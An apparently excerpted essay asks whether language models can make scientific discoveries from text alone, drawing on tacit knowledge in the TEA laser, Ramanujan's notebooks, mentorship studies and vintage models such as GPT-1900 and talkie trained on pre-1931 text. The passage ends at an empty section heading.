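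A copy of Dennett has to get almost everything it needs from other people's text, including English, facts about the brain, the views he argued against and the way a philosophical objection works. Dennett learned most of this from other people too, but the copy's reliance on their text makes its answers hard to interpret. If it gives a good answer, the skill may have come from other philosophers' work, and Dennett's books may have supplied only the position and tone. Fine-tuning the same base model on an equal amount of another philosopher's work would help separate what the copy learned from Dennett from what it learned from others.

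The survey simulations also draw on the general text the models were trained on. A participant in Park's study might mention being enrolled in school, and the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no boss, even if the participant never said so. Peng's twins reproduced the well-known finding that people tend to stick with a preselected option, but the effect disappeared in a new version of the experiment. The twins had probably learned the published result instead of predicting what their human counterparts would do. They also tended to correctly answer factual questions that the real people got wrong.

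### Sampling one model many times

If copying individuals is hard, one model might produce the same variety of answers if it is sampled many times. The sampling temperature can't be too low, or rare answers will disappear, as rare chess moves do.

Even at a temperature of 1, sampling many answers wouldn't reproduce individual physicists. If half of all physicists approached every problem by thinking about whole paths, like Feynman, and the other half always used the Hamiltonian method, a perfect predictor that started afresh on each problem would choose each method half the time. Over ten problems, only one run in 512 would use the same method throughout. Keeping all ten problems in one context would fix this, because the first answer would show which kind of physicist the model was predicting.

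Existing models tend to produce simulated people who are too consistent. Real people hold odd combinations of views more often. The average strength of the correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among Park's participants, 0.36 among simulations based on demographics, and 0.21 among simulations based on interviews and surveys. The simulations' answers also varied too little from one another, with 70% of the real spread when based on demographics alone and 87% when based on interviews and surveys. Peng's simulated twins varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes.

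Adding randomness can restore the spread, but it weakens the correlation between the twins and the people they copy. If a set of twins has 70% of the real spread and a correlation of 0.20, adding enough noise to restore the full spread will cut the correlation to 0.14.

Researchers disagree about how alike models' answers are on open-ended tasks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they are strikingly uniform. In one example, models were asked to write a metaphor involving time, and their answers seemed to fall into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that they did not fall into two groups. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more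 than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

Personality prompts made the results of Earle's picture-breeding models more varied, though some were just noise. Fine-tuning a separate model on each author changed the prose enough that a detector rarely recognised it as AI writing. But each model needed a real author's books, so this method copies variety that people have already produced.

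## How people learn, or fail to learn, from finished work

Scientists try to learn from one another's finished work, and sometimes they fail. If experienced people still can't do something after reading everything written about it, the written record probably lacks something they need. Successes are harder to interpret, because every human reader also has an inherited brain, a childhood and years of schooling, any of which may have supplied what the record lacked.

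### A laser nobody could build from the papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had run a gas laser above about half that pressure, because electricity tends to arc through dense gas instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. Their laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

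Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories tried to build TEA lasers. Several people he spoke to had tried using written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories with working lasers had learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or by moving staff between the two. It also mattered whom they asked. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

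In a later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. A circuit diagram shows a wire from a capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long it should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The wire's inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, then stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

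Builders could also pick up requirements that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group tried to follow the equations and could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

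Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the successful laboratories couldn't have described everything even if they had wanted to, because they didn't know which details mattered. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

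Once someone notices that the wire has to be short, they can say so in a sentence. Much of the knowledge in this story, then, could have been written down but wasn't. Collins mentions a later article so thorough that it listed the manufacturers' part numbers, though an American group following it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. He also grants that a new, experimental field was unusually well suited to his argument.

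Collins claimed more broadly that all knowledge rests partly on *tacit* rules, which may be impossible to state in full. A pupil solving an equation has to know, among other things, that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, that it can stand for any number, and that it keeps its value within a problem but not between problems. Collins argued that even a list of every past use of *x* wouldn't tell anyone how to use it in future. Language models are good evidence against this last claim, since they have learned from past uses and can use *x* correctly in new problems.

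In a review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Taber describes a later version of the idea, in which an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual. Collins uses it to explain why people can interpret a social situation and machines can't. But text contains a lot about how people talk and behave, so a model may learn more of this social knowledge than Collins expected, though it is likely to learn less about where to put a capacitor.

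In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons laboratories also depend on unwritten skill and would lose part of their ability if their designers stopped work and trained no successors.

### Ramanujan and the book of results

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan learned a great deal from results printed with little of their working. At 15, in southern India, he borrowed a collection of about 6,000 theorems compiled by George Carr, a Cambridge tutor. It contained few proofs, most of them sketchy, but Berndt (1985) writes in *Ramanujan's Notebooks* that no other book influenced him more. Ramanujan failed his college examinations and worked largely alone for years, filling notebooks with his own results. In 1913, while he was a clerk in Madras, he sent some to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. A few were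 false and others were already known, but many were new, and Hardy helped bring him to England.

Carr's book was only part of Ramanujan's education. At 12 he had mastered a trigonometry textbook that explained subjects such as infinite series in some detail. A schoolfellow remembered that he enjoyed verifying Carr's formulae. A formula without a proof can serve as an exercise with its answer supplied, so the book gave him thousands of exercises for which he had to produce the working himself. Learning this way is closer to reinforcement learning on problems with known answers than to imitation.

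Hardy wrote in his obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, that Ramanujan relied on numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians. One of Ramanujan's discoveries concerned the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum. There are five ways to write 4, namely 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. There are 30 ways to write 9 and 135 ways to write 14, so all three totals are multiples of 5. Ramanujan proved that the pattern continues for 19, 24 and every fifth number after that.

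Examples misled Ramanujan about prime numbers. He thought his formulae gave the number of primes below any limit with negligible error, but they were much less accurate. Hardy blamed Ramanujan's ignorance of the theory of functions of a complex variable, a subject missing from Carr's book. Calculating examples is a poor safeguard against such mistakes. One standard estimate of the number of primes below a limit is too high in every case anyone has checked, yet Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

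#### Proving the results without recovering the method

Ramanujan left three notebooks containing 3,000 to 4,000 theorems and hardly any proofs, according to the University of Illinois' *The Editing of Ramanujan's Notebooks*. Paper was expensive, so he did most of his working on a slate. Two British mathematicians began editing the notebooks in 1929, expecting to take five years, but never finished. Berndt's first volume on the notebooks covers 759 results. He proves each one or cites a proof, except for a few entries he couldn't interpret and some that were wrong. Yet he writes that for most of Ramanujan's work "we have no idea how Ramanujan made his discoveries".

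Checking a result takes a different ability from finding it. Hardy once told Ramanujan that the number of the taxi he had arrived in, 1729, seemed rather dull. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Anyone can confirm that 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³ both equal 1,729, and can rule out smaller numbers by working through the 66 sums of two cubes from 1³ to 11³. But doing this won't help them notice what is interesting about another number. Similarly, a model that proved every theorem in Ramanujan's notebooks would show that it could prove things he had thought worth writing down, but not that it could find such things itself.

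Ramanujan couldn't give Hardy a coherent account of how he reached his results, so even a willing expert may be unable to supply the steps that the finished work leaves out. Hardy believed that all mathematicians think in basically the same way, and he did not conclude that Ramanujan had some special secret.

Hardy and Berndt disagree about what more training would have done for Ramanujan. Hardy thought Ramanujan would have made more discoveries, and more important ones, if someone had "caught and tamed" him a little in his youth, though he would also have been "less of a Ramanujan". Berndt thinks a demand for rigorous proofs would have greatly reduced his output. Ramanujan's sketched proof of one deep and beautiful formula doesn't work even for his own examples, and a better-trained man might have thrown the formula away.

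### Losing a colleague, or choosing a mentor

Larger studies have tried to measure how much scientists gain from knowing an exceptional scientist personally. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 leading US life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of the stars' co-authors and compared them with similar scientists whose own star co-authors hadn't died.

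After a star died, the co-authors' output of papers, weighted by how often other papers cite the journals, fell by about 8%. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%. The loss took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of recovery.

The star's published papers were all still available, so the co-authors had lost something else. Azoulay and colleagues think it was mainly a source of ideas. Their estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with about 6% for the rest. Co-authors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that losing hands-on help wasn't the main cause, although institutions may have compensated their own staff. Losing the star's influence doesn't seem to explain the fall either, because it was no larger when the star had connections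 to the committees that award research grants. However, the researchers couldn't rule out the star's influence over journals.

A scientist who dies also stops publishing, however, so the co-authors lost future papers as well as conversations. There is weak evidence that personal contact mattered. Some co-authors had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of long author lists, so they probably had little contact with the star, and they had no net loss. But the difference between them and the other co-authors was only marginally significant, and it shrank when the researchers allowed for how often and how recently each co-author had worked with the star.

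Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied students instead of colleagues, using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who had similar records up to that point but never won one. They counted only the future winners' students who graduated before the prize. The table gives these students' chance of success relative to that of the other mentors' students, where 1 means no difference.

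| Student's later success | Raw comparison | After statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and was among the most cited quarter of the field | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The adjustment accounts for factors such as the students' own citations and number of co-authors. Good mentoring may improve these too, in which case the adjusted figures understate its effect.

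The figures could also overstate how much students learned from their mentors, because nobody assigned the students to mentors at random. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* cites interviews in which most American Nobel laureates described choosing their mentors carefully, generally before either student or mentor had won the prize. Students who can spot a future prizewinner may be unusually able themselves. A mentor's connections may also help, since Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* reports that prizes tend to stay within narrow networks. But the prizewinners' students and the non-winners' students got similar first jobs, and for about ten years the non-winners' students had the better records, with an average of 37 citations a year compared with 28.

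The students who did best worked on topics unlike their mentors' and wrote few papers with them. If mentors pass on something valuable, it probably isn't the contents of their papers. It may be judgement about which problems are worth working on. GPT-5.1 failed to pick up that judgement when Gu and colleagues gave it a researcher's publications. But neither Ma and colleagues nor the study of star scientists had a comparison group of students who had studied a future prizewinner's papers closely without ever meeting the author.

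### Identical mice that grew apart

Two students of the same mentor can turn out very differently, partly through chance variation. To see how such differences arise, Freund and colleagues (2013) put 40 genetically near-identical female mice in one large enclosure for three months. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints their paper with notes. Each mouse carried a tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers measured how evenly each mouse spread its time around the enclosure, using a quantity called roaming entropy:

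H = −Σ p log p, summed over the antennas

Here p is the probability of finding the mouse at a given antenna. A mouse that always stays by one antenna scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among all 20 gets the highest possible score.

The researchers added up each mouse's scores over four periods, and the variance between mice in these totals grew 22-fold. It would have grown 16-fold even if every mouse had kept exactly the same habits, because each total would have quadrupled. The mice's early scores did not reliably predict how much they would roam later, which is better evidence that they grew apart. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a repeat with 38 mice in which the differences grew again when each period was analyzed separately.

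Mice that roamed more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. It isn't clear which caused which. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 mice in an enriched environment with 40 in standard cages and found that enrichment increased variation between individuals in only some traits.

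Some of the variation may not have been due to chance. Freund and colleagues took mice from as many litters as possible, so the animals had different mothers. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that differences in maternal care are associated with differences in behaviour even among inbred pups. Variation that looks random can therefore come from developmental history that nobody recorded. The mice also differed in how much they explored, which is very different from differing in skill.

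### Does exceptional ability need luck?

Chance may explain why a particular person became exceptional, even if some people would become exceptional without it. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that chance accounts for a fifth of its variance. In a population of 100 million, about 100 people will be at least 4.75 standard deviations above average. If only the chance variation were removed, the curve would be about a tenth narrower, and about five people would reach the same level of ability. In this example, chance makes exceptional people much more common and strongly influences who they are, but a few would still exist without it.

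This calculation assumes that luck only adds to ability or subtracts from it. If some achievements require a rare combination of accidents, such as Feynman's years on a wrong idea followed by a meeting at a party, removing chance could do more harm. But engineers can produce variation in AI systems without varying their upbringing. They can train several models from different random starting weights, or have one model make many different attempts, and keep whatever works best.

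The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argues that chance plays a large part in creative work. Building on an idea of Donald Campbell's, he says that creators make many varied attempts without knowing which will succeed, and then select the good ones. If each attempt has about the same odds, the people with the most successes will usually have the most failures too. For example, if every paper has a 1% chance of being a major discovery, someone who writes 20 papers has an 18% chance of making at least one, and someone who writes 200 has an 87% chance.

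Critics such as Robert Sternberg object that experts' attempts aren't blind, because knowledge steers them towards promising ideas. Robert Weisberg made a similar argument using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, which he thought developed in an orderly way from an early plan. Simonton came to treat blindness as a matter of degree.

Both luck and knowledge helped improve the TEA laser. Its developers replaced a row of pins with fins, which worked badly. They guessed that the electric field was too even and added wires to disturb it. The laser improved, but not for the reason they expected. They were lucky, but their guess about the field came from knowing how gas lasers behave. Ramanujan also tried and revised many hypotheses, but Hardy credited him with "a feeling for form", which presumably kept him from testing formulae at random.

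The critics' point applies to models too. A model that generates and checks many attempts may still run out of them before it finds anything if it has poor judgement about what to try.

### From human readers to models

A model can read far more than the British physicists did, and one text may contain what another leaves out. Someone Collins interviewed compared the laser's electrical arrangements to the "black art" of building radar transmitters. A model that had read about both radar and lasers might suggest shortening the wire. But this works only if someone has written the relevant fact down. When nobody knew which details mattered, the physicists had to find out by changing the apparatus. A model can't do that by reading, though it could propose changes for people or laboratory robots to try.

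Ramanujan's example applies most directly to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many results and a model can practise on far more problems than Carr's book contained. It is weaker evidence of what reading alone can teach, because he had a good school education before he opened the book, and afterwards each discovery changed what he could do next. A model has to get the equivalent of that schooling from other people's text, and it will keep changing only if someone keeps training it.

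Models have no ordinary mentors, but people grade their answers, and automatic checkers can correct them far more often than any supervisor could. This feedback may replace much of what a student learns from having a proof or a program marked. It is less likely to replace a mentor's advice to drop a problem or to spend years on an unfashionable one, because scientists rarely write such advice down and it can take a decade to find out whether it was good.

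## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

With old discoveries, we already know which problems were worth pursuing. Researchers can train a model only on text from before a discovery, give it the evidence scientists had at the time, and see whether it makes the discovery too. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls these *vintage* language models.

A modern model can't take this test fairly, because it has probably read about the discovery. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel argues that outsiders can't verify that a model's finding is new if they can't search its training data. Telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly relevant to a question. For example, a model playing a travel agent in 1936 might steer customers away from the airship Hindenburg, which burned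 in 1937, without mentioning the fire. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms, but a model may still recognise a famous idea in plain words.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hassabis sees this as a test for artificial general intelligence.

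A proposal from May 2026 sets out a fuller procedure. An expert committee chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The system learns only from that material. The testers tell it which problems scientists were stuck on, while trying not to point to the clues that turned out to matter. It can ask for experimental results, and the testers supply any that scientists of the period could have obtained. If they could not have done an experiment, the system can design a way to do it, and the testers carry it out. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better. The test ends when the system says it has succeeded, gives up, or asserts a wrong answer.

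Einstein would have failed under that last rule. Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity in 1913 with the wrong equations. They had already found nearly the right ones, but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields. Einstein thought only details remained, but he didn't publish the correct equations until November 1915.

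Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 also makes the task easier than it sounds. Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, while writing a review of relativity that he then included it in. A model trained on German physics up to 1911 would already have the starting point of general relativity and would only have to finish the theory, though that was still very hard and took Einstein years.

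Special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, shows why formal equivalence is a poor pass mark. Other physicists already had its formula for the time t′ measured by someone moving at speed v:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for someone at rest, and c is the speed of light. Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time". Einstein said that it was simply time, so a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light really records only 8 seconds while clocks at rest record 10. A model could copy the formula from its training text without making Einstein's discovery, so the graders would have to ask it to explain what the formula means.

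### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a vintage model called Machina Mirabilis and released versions of it as GPT-1900. It has 3.29 billion weights, and its base model learned from about 22 billion tokens. Hla wanted to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator who can't tell whether the elevator is accelerating through space or standing still on Earth.

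The model usually failed. According to 张, it could produce plausible physical language but was mostly imitating old texts. Its best-known near miss was an explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers energy in packets of size hf, where f is its frequency and h is a constant. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts and a packet of red light about 1.8. If it takes 2.3 electronvolts to free an electron from a metal, dim violet light can free electrons but even very bright red light can't. The idea of pulses alone doesn't lead to this prediction. The idea may not be new either, because nineteenth-century books discussed Newton's older theory that light consists of particles.

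The model also had a lot of help after its initial training. Its conversational version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had already introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts, so some of those texts may have mentioned it. The model was then trained on 32,489 pairs of questions and answers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers used for tuning came from modern language models.

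Hla then used reinforcement learning to train *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, rewarding the model for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. The task supplied the fact that the model's physics failed, and the model had to work out why. Historically, recognizing that the physics failed was a large part of the problem. Astronomers who noticed that Mercury strayed slightly from its predicted orbit blamed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, and kept Newton's theory of gravity.

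A reward from someone who knows the right answer can also pass some of that answer to the model. Each reward carries little information, as Turing pointed out, but it could add up over this version's 385 training steps. Hla chose that point in training because the model's score on his physics test peaked there, at 0.58. Picking the best of several scores on one test tends to overstate ability, so a fair measure would need new problems.

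### talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Training it took about 47 times as much computation as training GPT-1900's base model, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web.

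The twin did better on average, even at questions someone in 1930 could have answered. Removing the questions that depended on later knowledge closed about half the gap. The two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic, so most of the remaining difference may come from what the old text covers and how badly software has transcribed it.

The team's most original test used Python, a programming language from 1991. They showed vintage models of several sizes a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts to write a new one. This resembles Byrnes's linear algebra thought experiment, because the model has to learn an unfamiliar subject from its context. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models did, though they improved slowly with size. Every program they got right was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

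In one problem, the model was given a program that encodes messages by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write a program to decode them. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse. That may be right, but with 100 attempts it could also have found the change by trying small edits.

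Poor scanning makes all these results harder to interpret. Text published in 1930 wasn't digital, so software has to read it from images of pages. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". Models trained on such text got only 30% as much from a given amount of computation as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Scanning errors probably damage equations more than prose, because one wrong symbol can change an equation's meaning, and this would particularly handicap a model meant to learn physics.

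Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest vintage models. Levine's team thinks it can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Later knowledge that slips in

Old text is hard to separate from new text. A library may record the wrong date for a document, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the released version has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

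TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but its output included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues, who built the model, traced both leaks to volumes of long-running series. The library's records gave the year each series began, so the filter let in volumes published decades later.

To measure leakage, the researchers tested several vintage models on historical events. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones (about nine events). If its success rate is the same for leaked events as for earlier ones, roughly 1.7% of the later events leaked (0.9 ÷ 53.3). The true share could be higher, because models tend not to retain facts that appear only once or twice in their training text, or lower, if some answers were correct by chance.

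Even a very good filter can let in a lot of text from after the cutoff. If one document in 10,000 in talkie's training data were from after 1930, and these documents were of average length, they would contain 26 million tokens, or about 200 books' worth of text. That text could include an introduction to quantum mechanics. A model trained on it might seem to make a discovery, and the researchers would have to search the training data to find out whether the idea came from there.

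Later training can add modern influence too. Levine and colleagues took example conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it. After this kind of training, an earlier version began answering in lists, as modern websites often do. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing the answers in their training examples to contain only words from a source passage written before 1914, plus common words such as "the". This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, though Claude still wrote some of the questions.

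### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Simulated data allow a cleaner experiment than old books do. As discussed earlier, a model that predicted Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars would probably learn something about how planets move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated many solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

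The researchers then trained the model a little further on examples of the force acting on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. If the model had learned this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to predict forces. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers looked for a formula that fitted them, they found a different one for each group of solar systems, none of which resembled Newton's.

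Models trained on the board game Othello similarly tended to treat positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the boards differed. Predicting a legal next move requires knowing only which moves are legal, so training did little to make the models distinguish such positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the design of the orbit model caused much of the trouble. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, represented by numbers that were random at the start of training. At first, therefore, neighbouring points had representations no more alike than those of distant points. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model's map of space was too rough to give the accurate distances needed to calculate gravity.

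Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates themselves and added noise to them during training so it would learn to handle its own small errors. The model learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler might have done. When they restricted it to the last few positions, it calculated forces instead.

To see why a short memory helps, suppose time advances in small steps of length d. If G is the constant of gravity and M is the mass of the sun, Newton's laws give approximately

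next position = 2 × current − previous − d² · GM · current / (distance from the sun)³

In Liu's units, GM is 1 and d is 0.2. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 that was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). The first two terms continue its motion in a straight line, to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). A model that knows how gravity works therefore needs only two positions to make a good prediction. A model with a long memory can fit an ellipse instead of learning about gravity.

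Both methods predict ordinary orbits, but only the force law can predict what happens if a rocket engine pushes on the planet. As with the two skull networks, which method a network learns depends on the details of its training. Liu and colleagues chose those details knowing what Newton had found. They argue, fairly, that smoothness and short memory are very general assumptions, but a researcher looking for an unknown law might not know to shorten the memory.

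Finding Newton's law is also a high standard for a model. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, 78 years after Kepler published his first two laws.

### Zahavy's missing leap

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't make the sort of discovery that Einstein did. He distinguishes deduction, induction and *abduction*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for guessing at an explanation. If you know that rain wets the street and that it rained, you can deduce that the street is wet. If you see wet streets after every shower, you can infer by induction that rain wets them. If you see a wet street, you can guess by abduction that it rained.

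Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction. He says a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. But he calls such models "structurally incapable" of the leap to those assumptions.

One of Zahavy's reasons is that Einstein had almost no data to explain. Newton's theory made so few errors that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have gained little by replacing it. Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted, which is about one part in 12 million of the angle the planet travelled in its roughly 415 orbits during that time. Zahavy thinks a system looking for the simplest fit would have added a hidden planet, as astronomers did. That was a sensible guess, since the same reasoning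 about Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846.

However, a language model also learns from physicists' arguments about what is wrong with their theories, not only from planetary positions. Einstein was motivated mainly by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could detect such a conflict in the literature. General relativity is also unusual in how little data prompted it. Planck introduced energy quanta to explain measurements of heat radiation, so scarce data can't explain why a model would miss every theory of that importance.

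Zahavy's other reason is that Einstein relied on imagined physical sensations. Einstein pictured a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and only later put the idea into equations. Zahavy says language models manipulate words without access to what the words refer to. He suggests giving AI systems a *world model*, a simulated physical world in which they could act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens.

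Such a simulation might help, but it wouldn't supply Einstein's idea, because Newton's theory already predicts what the person in the elevator sees. An object's mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls it and how hard it is to accelerate, and these effects cancel, so everything falls at the same rate. In a rocket accelerating at that rate, dropped objects reach the floor in the same way. Physicists already knew that the two kinds of mass, gravitational and inertial, agreed to about one part in a billion. Einstein's contribution was to treat this agreement as a fundamental fact about gravity instead of a coincidence. One system might not think of that even after watching the simulation many times, while another could perhaps think of it from a written description.

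Abduction also comes in easier and harder forms. Guessing that it rained requires only a familiar rule, and diagnosing an illness is much the same. Zahavy's definition also includes inventing a new rule, and his argument depends on that part. He could show that models are bad at inventing rules without showing that they are bad at abduction in general. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes models' ability to infer hidden explanations as poorly understood and introduces a test for it.

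Machina Mirabilis's failure to reach general relativity is only weak evidence for Zahavy's view. Hla gave it the elevator thought experiment, which supplies much of the intuition that Zahavy thinks models can't produce. The model was apparently also too weak for the later steps, which Zahavy thinks a good modern model could manage.

AI-generated mathematics is better evidence against Zahavy. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit experiments, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions. But Mullainathan also said that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's breakthrough. Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, though he thinks mathematicians have to make leaps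 too. So the disproof weakens the claim that models can't introduce new concepts, but leaves open whether they could find a new foundation for physics.

### Why the failures are weak evidence

The vintage models do poorly on science that schoolchildren know. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

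| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the gap comes from modern wording. When the researchers rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but was still well ahead. Vintage models also know much less about their own era than modern models do. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

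GPT-1900 can also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, filling notebooks, learning new mathematics from Grossmann and abandoning several attempts, work that the model can't do in a single short answer.

Nearly every physicist who read the same papers also missed these theories. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light waves. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many physicists, including Michelson, went on believing in the ether. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to hide its effect. Lorentz could still do original physics, so missing these theories doesn't show that a model can't.

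Suppose a model is as good as a physicist who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular theory. If it makes 100 independent attempts, it has about a 90% chance of failing every time. That chance drops to 5% only after about 3,000 attempts. Repeated attempts by one model may resemble one another much more than the work of different physicists does, in which case even 3,000 failures would be weaker evidence that the model is less capable than the physicist.

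### A more decisive test

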